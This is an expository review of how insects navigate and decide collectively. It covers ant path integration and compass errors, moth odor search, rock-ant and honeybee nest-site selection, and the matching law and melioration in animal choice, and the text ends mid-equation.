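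The insects seem to use a simpler method. Ultraviolet receptors along the upper rim of each eye are each most sensitive to one direction of vibration, and together they form a fan that roughly matches the pattern in the sky. As the insect turns, their combined response rises and falls, peaking when the insect lines up with the solar meridian. The insect can therefore find its bearings without identifying any particular patch of sky.

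Wehner suggests that the brain pools the receptors into a few broad signals, probably only three, which then drive cells that each respond most strongly to one compass heading. Pooling would discard all information about individual patches. But much of what researchers know about these brain cells comes from crickets and locusts, while the behavioral tests used bees and ants.

The drawback of this design is that the fan stays the same while the pattern in the sky changes as the sun rises. When the insect sees the whole sky, the mismatches on either side of the solar meridian cancel out. If it sees only a small patch, the mismatches do not cancel, and the fan matches the sky best when the insect faces somewhat away from the meridian. Bees and ants make the resulting errors, and researchers used these errors to work out the shape of the fan's internal template.

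These errors matter only if the view changes during a trip. Suppose an ant's compass reads 20 degrees too high throughout. An outward course of 50 degrees registers as 70, so the ant heads home at a reading of 250. Its true course is then 230 degrees, the reverse of its outward course. Wehner reports that the errors disappeared when ants had the same restricted view of the sky in training and in the test.

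In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) used the compass errors to investigate what ants remember. They trained ants to visit two feeders, 4.1 meters apart, through separate channels from the nest. The channel walls hid the landscape and left only a strip of sky visible. They then removed the food and opened a new channel that ran past the first feeder and toward the second. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the side of the second feeder. Of 17 ants that had visited only the first feeder, 8 made their first turn on one side and 9 on the other.

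Voegeli and colleagues used earlier measurements of the compass errors to calculate how far apart the feeders should seem to the ants. The calculated distance ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 meters, depending on the time of day. The ants' searches peaked closer to the mistaken positions predicted from these errors than to the true one. This is good evidence that the ants were using remembered directions and distances to take a shortcut they had never walked.

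Voegeli and colleagues propose that the ant takes such shortcuts by recalling the direction and distance from the nest to the second feeder, then walking until its current position estimate matches them. This explanation is simpler than a mental map, though such shortcuts have often counted as proof of one.

### Adding up the journey

The exact way to keep track of position is to add vectors. If an ant walks a distance *s*ₖ in direction θₖ on each part of its journey, its position relative to the nest is

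*x* = Σ*s*ₖ cos θₖ  *y* = Σ*s*ₖ sin θₖ.

Its distance from the nest is √(*x*² + *y*²), and the way home is opposite to the direction of the point (*x*, *y*).

The ant can do this without remembering its path. Suppose it is a distance *r* from the nest and takes a short step Δ*s* at an angle δ to the line from the nest. Its distance then grows by Δ*s* cos δ, and its direction from the nest changes by (Δ*s* sin δ)/*r* radians.

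In 1988, Martin Müller and Wehner tested whether ants find the exact direction home. They trained ants to run through a channel with one bend in it, captured them at the far end and released them on open ground. The ants consistently headed to one side of the true direction home. Müller and Wehner proposed that ants approximate the direction without using sines or cosines.

Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe the idea as averaging the directions of all the steps, weighted by the distance walked. Suppose that an ant walks 10 meters in direction 0, turns 90 degrees and walks another 5 meters. By exact addition, it is 11.2 meters from the nest in a direction of 26.6 degrees. The weighted average is

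(10 × 0 + 5 × 90)/15 = 30 degrees,

which is only 3.4 degrees off. But averaging fails when the ant turns sharply. If it turned around completely and walked 5 meters back toward the nest, the average would be 60 degrees, although its direction from the nest would still be 0.

The full version of Müller and Wehner's rule avoids this problem. With angles in degrees, each further meter changes the estimates by about

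change in direction = *k*(180 + δ)(180 − δ)δ/*r*  change in distance = 1 − |δ|/90,

where *k* is about 0.00004. When the ant walks straight back toward the nest, δ is 180, so its estimated direction stays the same and its estimated distance falls by 1 meter for every meter it walks.

In the example with a right-angle turn, the full rule gives a direction of about 37 degrees, an error of 10 degrees. The simple average is closer to the true direction, but the full rule describes the ants' behavior better. Wehner and colleagues report that it matched the ants' measured errors surprisingly well over a wide range of turns and approximately describes the results of similar experiments with bees, spiders and mammals, including people.

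Ants rarely make such large errors when they forage freely, because their normal pattern of movement makes the errors cancel out. For example, errors from left turns can offset errors from right turns. When an ant departs from this pattern, its errors are about the size and direction that the rule predicts.

### Stilts and stumps

Ants also need to know how far they have walked. They may count steps or do something equivalent, which could work because, according to Wehner and colleagues, an ant keeps a constant speed during a trip and its step length is constant at a given speed. Ants do not seem to judge distance by the energy they use, since loads of up to four times their body weight did not affect their estimates.

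Matthias Wittlinger, Wehner and Harald Wolf tested step counting in 2006 by changing the length of ants' legs. Ants walked 10 meters along a channel from their nest to a feeder. There the researchers lengthened some ants' legs with pig-bristle stilts and shortened others to stumps, then let the ants run home in a parallel channel. Ants with normal legs began to search for the nest after about 10.2 meters, those on stilts after about 15.3 meters, and those on stumps after about 5.75 meters.

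One would expect these results if the ants took the same number of steps home as on the way out. When the altered ants later walked both out from the nest and back on their new legs, they searched at close to the correct distance.

Ants use the apparent motion of the ground, as well as their steps, to judge distance. In earlier experiments, researchers moved a pattern beneath a transparent floor as ants walked over it, and the ants misjudged the distance. A simple count of steps would also overestimate the level distance across hills, because walking over them takes more steps than crossing the same distance on level ground. Yet *Cataglyphis* ants estimate the level distance accurately after crossing a series of hills, according to *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector*.

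### Vector addition in the insect brain

A formula that describes the ants' behavior need not describe the process in their brains, and trigonometry may be no harder for neurons than the arithmetic in Müller and Wehner's rule. Wehner and colleagues already warned against concluding from the rule that a small brain avoids trigonometry by approximating it.

Later work on the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain, supports this warning. In *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) recorded from neurons in bees and found that signals about compass heading and speed come together in this region. They also used electron microscopy to identify cells that could store the running total, and proposed a complete circuit for path integration and steering.

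In this circuit, as *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* explains, groups of compass cells represent eight directions, 45 degrees apart. Their activity forms a wave around these directions that peaks at the insect's current heading. Other cells accumulate the insect's speed, weighted by the compass signal. In simplified form, the cell for direction φ stores the total

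*A*(φ) = Σ*s*ₖ cos(θₖ − φ).

A sum of cosine waves with the same period is another cosine wave. The position of its peak gives the insect's exact direction from the nest, and the height of the peak gives the exact distance.

For the journey with the right-angle turn, the cell for 0 degrees stores 10 units, the cell for 45 degrees stores 10.6 and the cell for 90 degrees stores 5. The smooth wave through all eight cells' totals peaks at 26.6 degrees with a height of 11.2, which matches the direction and distance from vector addition. Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so they would have to represent negative totals as activity below some baseline.

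No cell in this circuit has to calculate a sine or cosine, because the shape of the compass response supplies it. The circuit adds vectors exactly because its layout matches the geometry of the problem, which is also why the fan of receptors works as a compass. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) shows that small, hypothetical additions to the circuit would also let an insect remember food sites and take shortcuts between them.

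In *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents*, Goldschmidt, Manoonpong and Dasgupta (2017) varied the number of neurons in a similar model. Beyond about 16 to 32 neurons per layer, adding more barely reduced the model's position error. That range is about the number of columns in part of the central complex.

Researchers have recorded this circuit's compass and speed inputs, but the role of its memory cells is still a hypothesis. An article on the preprint site preLights, *Can the insect path integration memory be a bump attractor*, describes a study by Pisokas and Hennig that found little support for one proposed way of storing the total.

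### Why ants still make errors

If the circuit can add vectors exactly, the ants' errors need another explanation. The stored total may leak away as the ant walks. The first leg of a journey would then count for less than the second, shifting the ant's estimate of its position toward the direction of the second leg. Goldschmidt and colleagues added a small leak to their model and reproduced the errors that Müller and Wehner had measured. *Evolving neural models of path integration* (Vickerstaff and Di Paolo, 2005), which used simulated evolution to produce networks that could find their way home, also supports a role for leaks.

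A simple calculation shows how similar the two explanations are. The table gives the error in direction after a 10-meter leg followed by a 5-meter leg. In the last column, the ant adds vectors correctly, but its stored total decays at 5.5 percent per meter. The calculation leaves out random noise.

| Turn between the legs | Averaging directions | Müller and Wehner's full rule | Vector addition with a leak |
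|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1° | 6° | 6° |
| 90° | 3° | 10° | 10° |
| 120° | 10° | 16° | 16° |
| 150° | 26° | 22° | 23° |

The full rule is an approximation that uses no trigonometry, and the leaky sum is an imperfect version of exact addition. The two differ by no more than about 1 degree, so no realistic measurement of direction in this experiment could distinguish them.

Distance is a better test of the leak. Ants underestimate how far they have traveled, and Lee and Kim (2013) note in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration* that the error grows with the length of the trip, as it would with a leak. But the leak in the table is too strong. With this leak, an ant that walked 20 meters straight out would stop about 11 meters short of the nest on its return. In measurements that Goldschmidt and colleagues cite, ants returning from 20 meters ended their runs a median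 of only 2.5 meters from the nest. A leak could still explain the errors in direction if ants correct their distances some other way, such as by remembering earlier trips.

Wehner and colleagues suggest that the errors may be useful. Slight changes to the settings of a model circuit by Georg Hartmann and Wehner could make it produce either the exact answer or the ants' answer, which suggests that selection could have removed the errors if they had been harmful. The errors also direct the ant toward the first leg of its outward journey, where it is more likely to find familiar landmarks. In the example with a right-angle turn, an error of 10 degrees would lead the ant across its outward path about 3.3 meters from the nest.

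The idea that ants' navigation errors help them find landmarks is plausible but hard to reconcile with the finding that the errors usually cancel out during normal foraging. Errors that cancel out don't change where an ant goes, so they could rarely lead it to a landmark. A direct test would compare how quickly ants get home with and without the errors in places with familiar landmarks.

An ant can recover from small errors, whatever their cause. If it does not find the nest where it expects to, it runs in loops of increasing size and keeps returning to the expected position. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* reports that ants returning from farther away search more widely, which makes sense because their errors are likely to be larger.

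### Following an odor upwind

A moth following the scent of a potential mate also widens its search when it loses the trail. Turbulent wind breaks the scent into scattered wisps, so the moth can't simply move toward stronger odor. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe a rule that works without a smooth gradient. While the concentration is above a threshold, the moth flies upwind, or "surges." When it loses the scent, it "casts" across the wind in wider and wider sweeps until it finds the scent again. The rule can fail because the wind changes direction and the plume meanders.

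An idealized version of casting shows why the sweeps should widen. Suppose a moth has lost a narrow, stationary plume that lies somewhere to its left or right. It flies 25 centimeters to one side, then 50 centimeters past its starting point on the other side, then 1 meter past it on the first side, and so on. If the plume is at least 25 centimeters from the starting point, the moth will find it after flying less than nine times the plume's distance from that point. The moth only has to remember how far to go before the next turn.

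If a moth knew that the plume was equally likely to be anywhere within 1 meter on either side, its best plan would be to search one side completely and then the other. It would fly 1.5 meters on average, compared with about 2.1 meters for the casting moth. But the casting moth would still find a plume that was more than 1 meter away.

A Bayesian searcher assigns a probability to every possible location of an odor source and updates all of these probabilities each time it detects the odor or fails to. On a grid of 100 by 100 locations, that means 10,000 probabilities. The best-known strategy of this kind is infotaxis, which Vergassola, Villermaux and Shraiman proposed in 2007. At each step, the searcher makes the move it expects will most reduce its uncertainty about the source's location.

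Voges, Chaffiol and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Reactive searching and infotaxis in odor source localization* (2014). They used signals from a moth's antenna to steer a robot that started 2 meters from a pheromone source. The robot followed either infotaxis or one of three preset rules that combined surging with different kinds of casting. The preset rules led to shorter paths when the pheromone was strong, while infotaxis did better when it was weak. Of all the strategies, surging with zigzag casting gave the shortest paths for a similar success rate. The result may not hold over longer distances, where detections are rarer and each one is more valuable to a searcher that can remember it.

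Finite-state controllers fall between these extremes. Such a controller has a few internal states, and its current state and latest odor reading determine its next move and next state. In *Olfactory search with finite-state controllers* (2023), Verano, Panizon and Celani optimized these controllers for finding an odor source. Even with few states, the controllers produced extended sequences of movement like those of living animals. Some states worked as approximate clocks and others as coarse maps. A casting moth may need only the clock, because it can set the width of its next sweep by the time since it last smelled the odor.

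## Colony decisions built from simple individual rules

A colony of ants or bees can make a choice that depends on many individuals following simple rules. Rock ants (*Temnothorax albipennis*, formerly *Leptothorax albipennis*) live in flat cracks in rock, in colonies of up to a few hundred workers. When their nest breaks open, they have to find another and move there together. Researchers can follow the whole process in a laboratory dish.

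### Measuring a nest in the dark

The new nest must be large enough for the colony. In *Ants estimate area using Buffon's needle*, Mallon and Franks (2000) gave 15 colonies a choice between a standard cavity and one five-eighths as large, and all 15 chose the standard one. A scout has to judge the area in the dark, in a space hundreds of times its own size. It usually makes at least two visits of about two minutes each. Mallon and Franks propose that it lays a scent trail on the first visit and responds to how often it crosses that trail on the second.

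The crossings contain information about area because of a result in geometry that goes back to the Comte de Buffon. If two sets of lines with total lengths *L* and *S* lie at random on a surface and cross *N* times, the estimated area is

*A* = 2*LS*/(π*N*).

The scouts walked a median of 726 millimeters on the first visit and 498 on the second. With these lengths, the formula gives about 230 crossings in a nest of 1,000 square millimeters and 460 in a nest half that size. An ant that always walks the same distance can therefore judge area from the number of crossings alone. Mugford and colleagues (2001) found in *The accuracy of Buffon's needle* that scouts keep the length of their first walk constant, whatever the size of the nest. Their paths are not truly random, but Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report that nests of half the area produced 1.96 times as many crossings, close to the ideal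 factor of 2.

Mallon and Franks also tested two other rules that scouts might use. One is to measure the length of the walls, but 10 of 13 colonies preferred a standard nest to a half-size nest with equally long walls. The other is to judge how far they can walk before hitting a wall. A partial barrier down the middle of a nest shortens that distance, yet 9 of 15 colonies chose the nest with the barrier.

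To test the crossing rule, the researchers covered the floor of a half-size nest with a plastic sheet that had holes over half its area. They pulled the sheet out after 15 minutes, removing about half of the scouts' trails. A scout using the rule should then mistake the nest for a full-size one. Colonies normally reject half-size nests, but 8 of 20 chose this one over a standard nest.

The result supports the rule, but too few colonies were tested to show that the two nests seemed equally large to the ants. In *Measurement of Space*, Şahin and Franks simulated a scout as a small robot and found that removing the sheet should make the half-size nest seem even larger than the standard one. They suggest that some colonies may have rejected the half-size nest because it seemed too large, or because they took the missing trail near the walls as a sign of gaps. The simulated scout could reliably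 tell full-size from half-size nests if it did not stay too close to the walls. Real scouts also need to check the walls for holes, so they have to compromise between measuring the nest and inspecting its walls.

### Recruiting nestmates

A scout that accepts a nest returns to the old one and leads a nestmate to the new site, a slow process called tandem running. The follower can inspect the nest and then lead others. Once the number of ants at the new site reaches a quorum, recruiters switch to carrying the remaining ants. Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter (2002), in *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*, found that only a third of the workers recruit, and that carrying brings in nestmates three times as fast as tandem running. An ant seems to need about two minutes to judge whether a nest has a quorum, according to *How ants use quorum sensing to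 estimate the average quality of a fluctuating resource*. *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* reports that ants of this related species detect the quorum through direct contact with each other.

Colonies may choose the better nest because scouts wait longer before recruiting to a poor one. Recruits bring more recruits, so a small head start can grow. For example, if the number of ants at each nest doubled every 20 minutes, a 20-minute head start would keep the better nest at twice the number of the other until it reached the quorum. Mallon, Pratt and Franks (2001), in *Individual and collective decision-making during nest site selection*, measured significantly longer delays at poor nests in four of six colonies, but they offered each colony only one new nest at a time.

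### Choosing without comparing

In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) propose that each ant has a fixed standard for nests. If a nest seems to meet it, the ant starts recruiting. Otherwise it keeps searching and forgets what it has seen. This rule needs no deliberate delays or comparisons between nests. In their simulation, standards vary between ants, and each assessment includes some random error. On average, a visiting ant accepts the good nest with a probability of 0.76 and the poor one with a probability of 0.24.

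The rule produces delays as a side effect. When only one nest is available, a scout that rejects it keeps coming back. At the average acceptance probabilities, it takes about 4.2 visits (1/0.24) to accept a poor nest and 1.3 to accept a good one. But when both nests are available, most scouts that reject the poor one find and accept the good one instead of returning. The difference in delay then usually disappears in simulations, and experiments that offered real colonies both nests also found no clear difference.

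The rule can also make ants look as if they compare nests. In an earlier experiment, 92 percent of ants that visited both nests recruited to the good one. The figure for simulated ants, which had no memory of other nests, was 98 percent.

Robinson and colleagues then tested the rule by fitting radio tags to 752 ants from six colonies and offering each colony one good nest and two equally poor ones. If ants compare nests, those that visit the good nest and then a poor one should tend to return to the good nest. If they follow the threshold rule, they should be just as likely to find the other poor nest. Only 20 ants visited the nests in this order before the quorum, of which 11 went back to the good nest and 9 went on to the other poor one.

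If each ant had a 75 percent chance of returning to the good nest, 11 or fewer of 20 would do so in only about 4 percent of experiments. The result is therefore evidence against a strong preference but provides little evidence about a weak one. Robinson and colleagues also could not rule out that ants adjust their standards after seeing each nest, because a model in which they do makes almost the same predictions.

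Because the ants' standards vary, the colony can distinguish between two nests that an average ant would accept. In the simulation, the average standard is 5 on an arbitrary scale, and the good nest scores 6. If every ant had a standard of exactly 5 and made no errors, all of them would accept both this nest and one that scored 7. With the simulated variation and errors, they accept the nest scoring 6 on 76 percent of visits and the nest scoring 7 on 92 percent. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, report that colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, choose the better option through yes-or-no responses with varying thresholds.

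### Speed, accuracy and the size of the quorum

A single scout that uses the threshold rule often chooses the wrong nest. Robinson and colleagues estimate that a searching scout returns to the nest it has just left about 70 percent of the time. If it is equally likely to find either nest first, it ends up accepting the good nest about 71 percent of the time. A quorum makes the colony more accurate because several ants must accept a nest before carrying begins. The table shows this effect, assuming that scouts decide independently and the colony chooses the first nest to reach the quorum.

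| Quorum | Chance that the good nest wins | Average number of acceptances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 1 |
| 3 | 85% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 91% | 6.8 |
| 10 | 97% | 14.0 |

Raising the quorum from 5 to 10 roughly doubles the number of acceptances needed and prevents about two-thirds of the remaining errors. Real scouts are not fully independent, because tandem runs bring more ants to whichever nest is already ahead.

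Colonies adjust this compromise to their circumstances. Nigel Franks and colleagues reported in 2003 that rock ants in harsh conditions lowered their quorum, moved sooner and chose less carefully. These colonies had already discovered all the available nests, so their mistakes did not come from failing to find the better one. In *A tunable algorithm for collective decision-making* (2006), Pratt and Sumpter found that ants use the same basic procedure in an emergency as when their old nest is intact, but vary how quickly they search for and accept new sites.

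A quorum can also make a colony both less likely to reject a good nest and less likely to accept a bad one. An individual that becomes less strict will accept more good nests but also more bad ones. Work by Max Wolf and colleagues, reviewed by Bose and colleagues (2017), shows that a group with a quorum can avoid this trade-off. If nine ants judged a nest independently, with the acceptance probabilities from the ant simulation, and the colony required five acceptances, it would accept a good nest 96 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a single ant. It would accept a poor nest 4 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for a single ant.

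### Dances and stop signals in honeybee swarms

A honeybee swarm of about 10,000 bees also chooses a home through its scouts, as Seeley, Visscher and Passino describe in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*. A returning scout uses a waggle dance to tell other bees where a site is. Unlike a rock ant, it almost always advertises a site it has discovered, even a poor one, but it dances longer and more vigorously for a better site.

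The scout also dances less after each visit, until it stops. This decay can magnify differences in quality. If one bee starts with 90 circuits of the dance and another with 45, and both make 15 fewer after each visit, the first makes 315 circuits in total and the second makes 90, so the first advertises 3.5 times as much after starting with only twice as many circuits.

List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) modeled how scouts combine other bees' dances with their own judgment. As *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023) explains, a bee that is not dancing starts to dance for site *j* with a probability that depends on two things: its chance π*ⱼ* of finding the site alone and the share *fⱼ* of bees already dancing for it. In each time step, this probability is

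*pⱼ* = (1 − λ)π*ⱼ* + λ*fⱼ*,

where λ measures how much bees rely on dances. The bee then inspects the site for itself, and the quality it finds affects how long it dances.

Suppose a bee has a 10 percent chance of finding each of two sites, and dances last an average of 10 time steps for the good site and 5 for the poor one. If bees ignore each other (λ = 0), two-thirds of the dancers eventually advertise the good site. If they rely heavily on each other's dances (λ = 0.8), 97 percent do. But copying helps only because bees still judge quality independently. If they danced equally long for both sites, neither site would have an advantage, and the swarm could favor one by chance.

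Bees also use stop signals to discourage dances for rival sites. A scout butts its head against a dancer, and according to BlueSci (2020), a student science magazine, the dancer becomes more likely to quit as these signals accumulate. The model in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* (2013) shows what this can achieve. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts committed to two sites and *u* the uncommitted share. If both sites have the same value *v*, support for the first changes at the rate

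d*a*/d*t* = *vu* − *a*/*v* + *vau* − σ*ab*.

The terms represent discovery, loss of interest, recruitment and stop signals, and σ is the strength of the stop signals. The equation for *b* has the same form.

Without stop signals, two excellent sites (*v* = 3) would each hold about 48 percent of the scouts, and the swarm could not decide. With σ = 3, a small chance lead grows until one site has 74 percent and the other 15. But if both sites are mediocre (*v* = 2), each stays at about 38 percent. A swarm that waits for one site to gain a majority would then keep searching, which leaves time to discover something better. In general, the deadlock breaks when

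σ > 4*v*³/(*v*² − 1)².

*Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (2017) calls this behavior "value-sensitive" because it depends on how good the sites are as well as on the difference between them. The result for two sites does not carry over directly to many. In *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, Reina and colleagues (2016) found that the main factor with many sites is how much time bees spend signaling compared with discovering sites for themselves. The best balance when all sites are equal differs from the best balance when one is superior, so they suggest that bees might do best to change the balance during the decision.

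### How close colonies can come to the optimal test

The standard for choosing between two options is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The decision-maker keeps a running total of the evidence, weighting each observation by how much more likely it would be if one option were better than if the other were, and decides when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. *Quantized response times are a signature of a neuronal bottleneck in decision* explains that, in a wide set of situations, this test gives the shortest average decision time for a given error rate.

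For the ants in the table, the test is to stop when one nest is ahead by a set number of acceptances. A required lead of 2 gives the right answer 86 percent of the time after an average of 3.4 acceptances, which is only slightly better than a quorum of 3. But a lead of 4 gives 97 percent accuracy after 9.0 acceptances, while a quorum of 10 needs 14.0 for the same accuracy. Waiting for a quorum is therefore nearly optimal when moderate accuracy is enough, but wasteful when the colony needs to be almost certain. To follow the better rule, though, ants would need a way to factor in support for the other nest.

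Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, argue that direct competition between groups of scouts could provide this. They adapted an analysis of brain models in which two groups of neurons accumulate evidence for different options. Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the activity of the groups, and let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be their inputs. Each group loses activity at a rate *k* and suppresses the other with strength *w*:

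d*y*₁ = (*I*₁ − *ky*₁ − *wy*₂) d*t* + noise
d*y*₂ = (*I*₂ − *ky*₂ − *wy*₁) d*t* + noise.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the difference, *x* = *y*₁ − *y*₂:

d*x* = [*I*₁ − *I*₂ + (*w* − *k*)*x*] d*t* + noise.

If *w* equals *k*, the term with *x* disappears and the difference becomes a running total of the evidence, as in the optimal test. If *k* is larger, old evidence fades, and if *w* is larger, early leads grow by themselves, so early evidence counts too much. In a colony, committed scouts take the place of active neurons, and competition must balance loss of interest in the same way. The argument also assumes that there are only two options and that the strength of the evidence and the level of noise stay constant during the decision.

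Marshall and colleagues got this result for bees by assuming that scouts can switch directly from one site to the other. But Seeley and Buhrman observed in 1999 that bees dancing for a losing site usually stop dancing instead of switching. Stop signals might supply the competition between sites instead. In the stop-signal model with two equal sites, a small lead *x* changes at the rate (*vu* − 1/*v*)*x*. This rate is zero at the point where the deadlock breaks, so the swarm would have to operate near that point to weigh early and late evidence equally. The point depends on *v*, so no fixed strength of stop signals would be ideal for every pair of sites.

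The test may also use the wrong measure of success for a colony choosing a home, because it counts every wrong choice as equally bad. Choosing the slightly worse of two excellent nests does very little harm, and it may be better than spending longer in the open to identify the best one.

### How trail-laying ants find short paths

Through feedback, a colony can also solve a problem that no single ant has the information to solve. In 1989, Simon Goss and colleagues connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with a short branch and a long one. The ants laid scent as they walked and tended to follow the stronger trail. At first they chose at random, but those on the short branch completed the trip sooner, so scent built up faster there. Soon most of the traffic was on the short branch, even though no ant had to measure or compare the two lengths.

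The system worked much less well when the researchers added the short branch after the ants had established a trail on the long one. Most ants then kept using the long branch. A formula that researchers fitted to similar experiments shows why. If *A* and *B* ants have already used the two branches, the next ant chooses the first with probability

(20 + *A*)² / [(20 + *A*)² + (20 + *B*)²].

After 100 crossings of the long branch and none of the new short one, the probability of choosing the short one is 400/14,800 (about 3 percent). Faster trips cannot help the short branch if it gets almost no traffic. In this respect, the rule is worse than even a crude comparison of travel times.

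Another species, the black garden ant (*Lasius niger*), has one more individual rule that can let a colony switch from a long branch to a short one that appears later. Ralph Beckers and colleagues reported in 1992 that these ants often turn back when a branch leads them too far from the direction of their goal. Their U-turns weaken the trail on the long branch.

### Colonies and lone ants

A group can also avoid errors that its members make alone. By the usual standard of rational choice, adding an inferior third option should not change the preference between the first two. In 2011, Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt tested this with *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a relative of the rock ant. They offered two nests, one with a darker interior and the other with a smaller entrance, both features that the ants like. They then added a decoy nest that was clearly worse than only one of them. Lone ants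 shifted toward the nest that was clearly better than the decoy, while whole colonies did not.

The difference probably comes from how ants divide the work. A lone ant has to visit several nests and may compare them, which would let a decoy distort its judgment. In a colony, most scouts see few nests and only need to accept or reject them. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, tested this explanation by measuring decision times. If an animal compares options directly, it should take longer to choose between two than to accept one. If it evaluates them in parallel and acts when any is good enough, a second option should speed up the decision. Decision times fitted the first pattern for lone ants and the second for colonies.

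Colonies are also less prone to choice overload, in which decisions get worse as the number of options increases. Sasaki and colleagues reported in 2013 that colonies were more accurate than lone ants when two nests were hard to tell apart, but less accurate when the difference was obvious. Recruitment combines many weak judgments, which helps with hard choices, but it can also amplify an early mistake that a single ant would have corrected by visiting the other nest.

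### Are the insects really this simple?

Many good examples of rules of thumb come from social insects, and Hutchinson and Gigerenzer consider several reasons why. Simple rules may help individuals coordinate, or small nervous systems may allow nothing more complicated. Biologists may also be more willing to see an ant as a robot than an animal that resembles us. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer themselves suspect that this way of explaining behavior became popular among people who study social insects, so each good example encouraged others to look for more. Insects might also look simple only because it is hard for researchers to observe what each one knows and does.

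The ants' abilities support part of this objection. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* reports that single *Temnothorax* workers can make the decisions a colony normally makes, and lone ants can compare two nests that are close together. Mallon and colleagues concluded that rock ant colonies combine distributed choice with direct decisions by well-informed ants. Bees choosing flowers may draw on memory, context and the colony's needs, according to *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*.

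The colony's choice alone doesn't show how much each scout computes. *Decentralized decision making by an ant colony* (2021), for example, models each scout as accumulating noisy evidence about several sites before choosing one, followed by the same kind of quorum. Distinguishing this process from a threshold rule requires records of individual ants, which are hard to get. Only 20 of the ants that Robinson and colleagues tagged could help show whether ants return to the best nest they have seen. Those records favor the threshold rule during an emigration, even though the ants can do more when they are alone.

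## Matching, melioration and probability matching

A colony's choice of nest is a single decision, but a foraging animal may choose between the same few food sources hundreds of times a day. Psychologists study repeated choice by giving an animal two keys or levers and setting a rule, or schedule, for when each one delivers a reward. On a variable-ratio schedule, every response has the same chance of producing a reward, as on a slot machine. On a variable-interval schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable delay and stays available until the animal responds.

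An interval schedule resembles a flower that slowly refills with nectar after a bee has emptied it. An animal that responds twice as fast doubles its rewards on a ratio schedule, but it may gain almost nothing on an interval schedule because it still has to wait for the next reward to become available.

### The matching law

In 1961, Richard Herrnstein let hungry pigeons peck at two keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule. He found that the share of pecks a bird gave to a key equaled the share of its food that came from that key. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the rates of pecking and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the rates of reward, then

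*B*₁/(*B*₁ + *B*₂) = *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₂).

Under the matching law, a pigeon that gets 40 rewards an hour from the left key and 20 from the right makes two-thirds of its pecks on the left. The law also implies that both keys yield the same average number of rewards per peck (*R*₁/*B*₁ = *R*₂/*B*₂).

The rewards in the formula are those the animal gets, which depend partly on its own choices. On two ratio schedules, for example, the return per peck on each key is fixed. If one key has a higher return, the bird can't make the returns equal by changing how it divides its pecks, so it can satisfy the law only by using a single key. Herrnstein and Loveland found in 1975 that pigeons usually settle on the better key, according to a summary by the website Behaviorist Book Club. That choice satisfies the matching law and also maximizes reward.

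Many animals depart from exact matching, so in 1974 William Baum proposed a generalized law with two adjustable numbers:

*B*₁/*B*₂ = *c*(*R*₁/*R*₂)^*s*.

Here *c* measures bias toward one option for reasons other than its rewards, and *s* is the animal's sensitivity to the ratio of rewards. If both equal 1, the formula reduces to the original law. The most common departure is undermatching, in which *s* is less than 1 and the animal chooses the poorer option more often than the original law predicts. With *s* = 0.8, an animal that gets four times as much food from one key responds on it only about three times as often as on the other. The generalized law fits more data than the original but rules out fewer possible results.

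### A choice where matching pays badly

Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, gives an example that separates matching from two kinds of maximizing. On each trial, a person chooses option A or option B. A pays with a probability of 0.03, like a ratio schedule. B works like an interval schedule. On each trial there is a probability of 0.02 that a reward loads into it, and the reward then stays until the person chooses B. On the *n*th trial after the last choice of B, the probability that B pays is

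1 − 0.98^*n*.

The best policy is to choose A twelve times and then B once. By then B has had 13 chances to load, so it gives a reward with probability 0.231. Each cycle of 13 trials yields 12 × 0.03 + 0.231 = 0.591 rewards, or 4.55 per 100 trials.

Someone who always picks the option more likely to give a reward on the current trial will alternate between A and B. Just after a choice of B, the chance that B gives a reward is only 0.02, so A is better. One trial later that chance has risen to 0.0396, so B is better. This policy yields 3.48 rewards per 100 trials.

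Matching requires the two options to have the same reward rate per choice. Since A always yields a reward on 3 percent of choices, B must do so too, and the person earns 3.00 rewards per 100 trials. That is a third less than the best policy earns and the same as the person would earn by always choosing A.

Prelec compares the problem to eating lunch at the same restaurant every day. One dish is ordinary but never gets worse, while the other is exotic and fully enjoyable only if the diner orders it rarely. A diner who orders the exotic dish until it is no more enjoyable than the ordinary one has ordered it far too often.

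### Melioration

Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed in 1980 that animals reach matching by a process they called melioration. The animal keeps track of each option's local rate of reward, which is the reward obtained from that option divided by the time spent on it. It then shifts toward the option with the higher local rate. On an interval schedule, this shift lowers that option's local rate, because fewer rewards have become available by the time the animal returns. The shifting stops when the local rates are equal, and the animal is then matching.

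*Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives Vaughan and Herrnstein's formal version of the rule. If *p*₁ is the share of choices the animal gives to option 1, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the local rates, then

d*p*₁/d*t* = *f*(*v*₁ − *v*₂),

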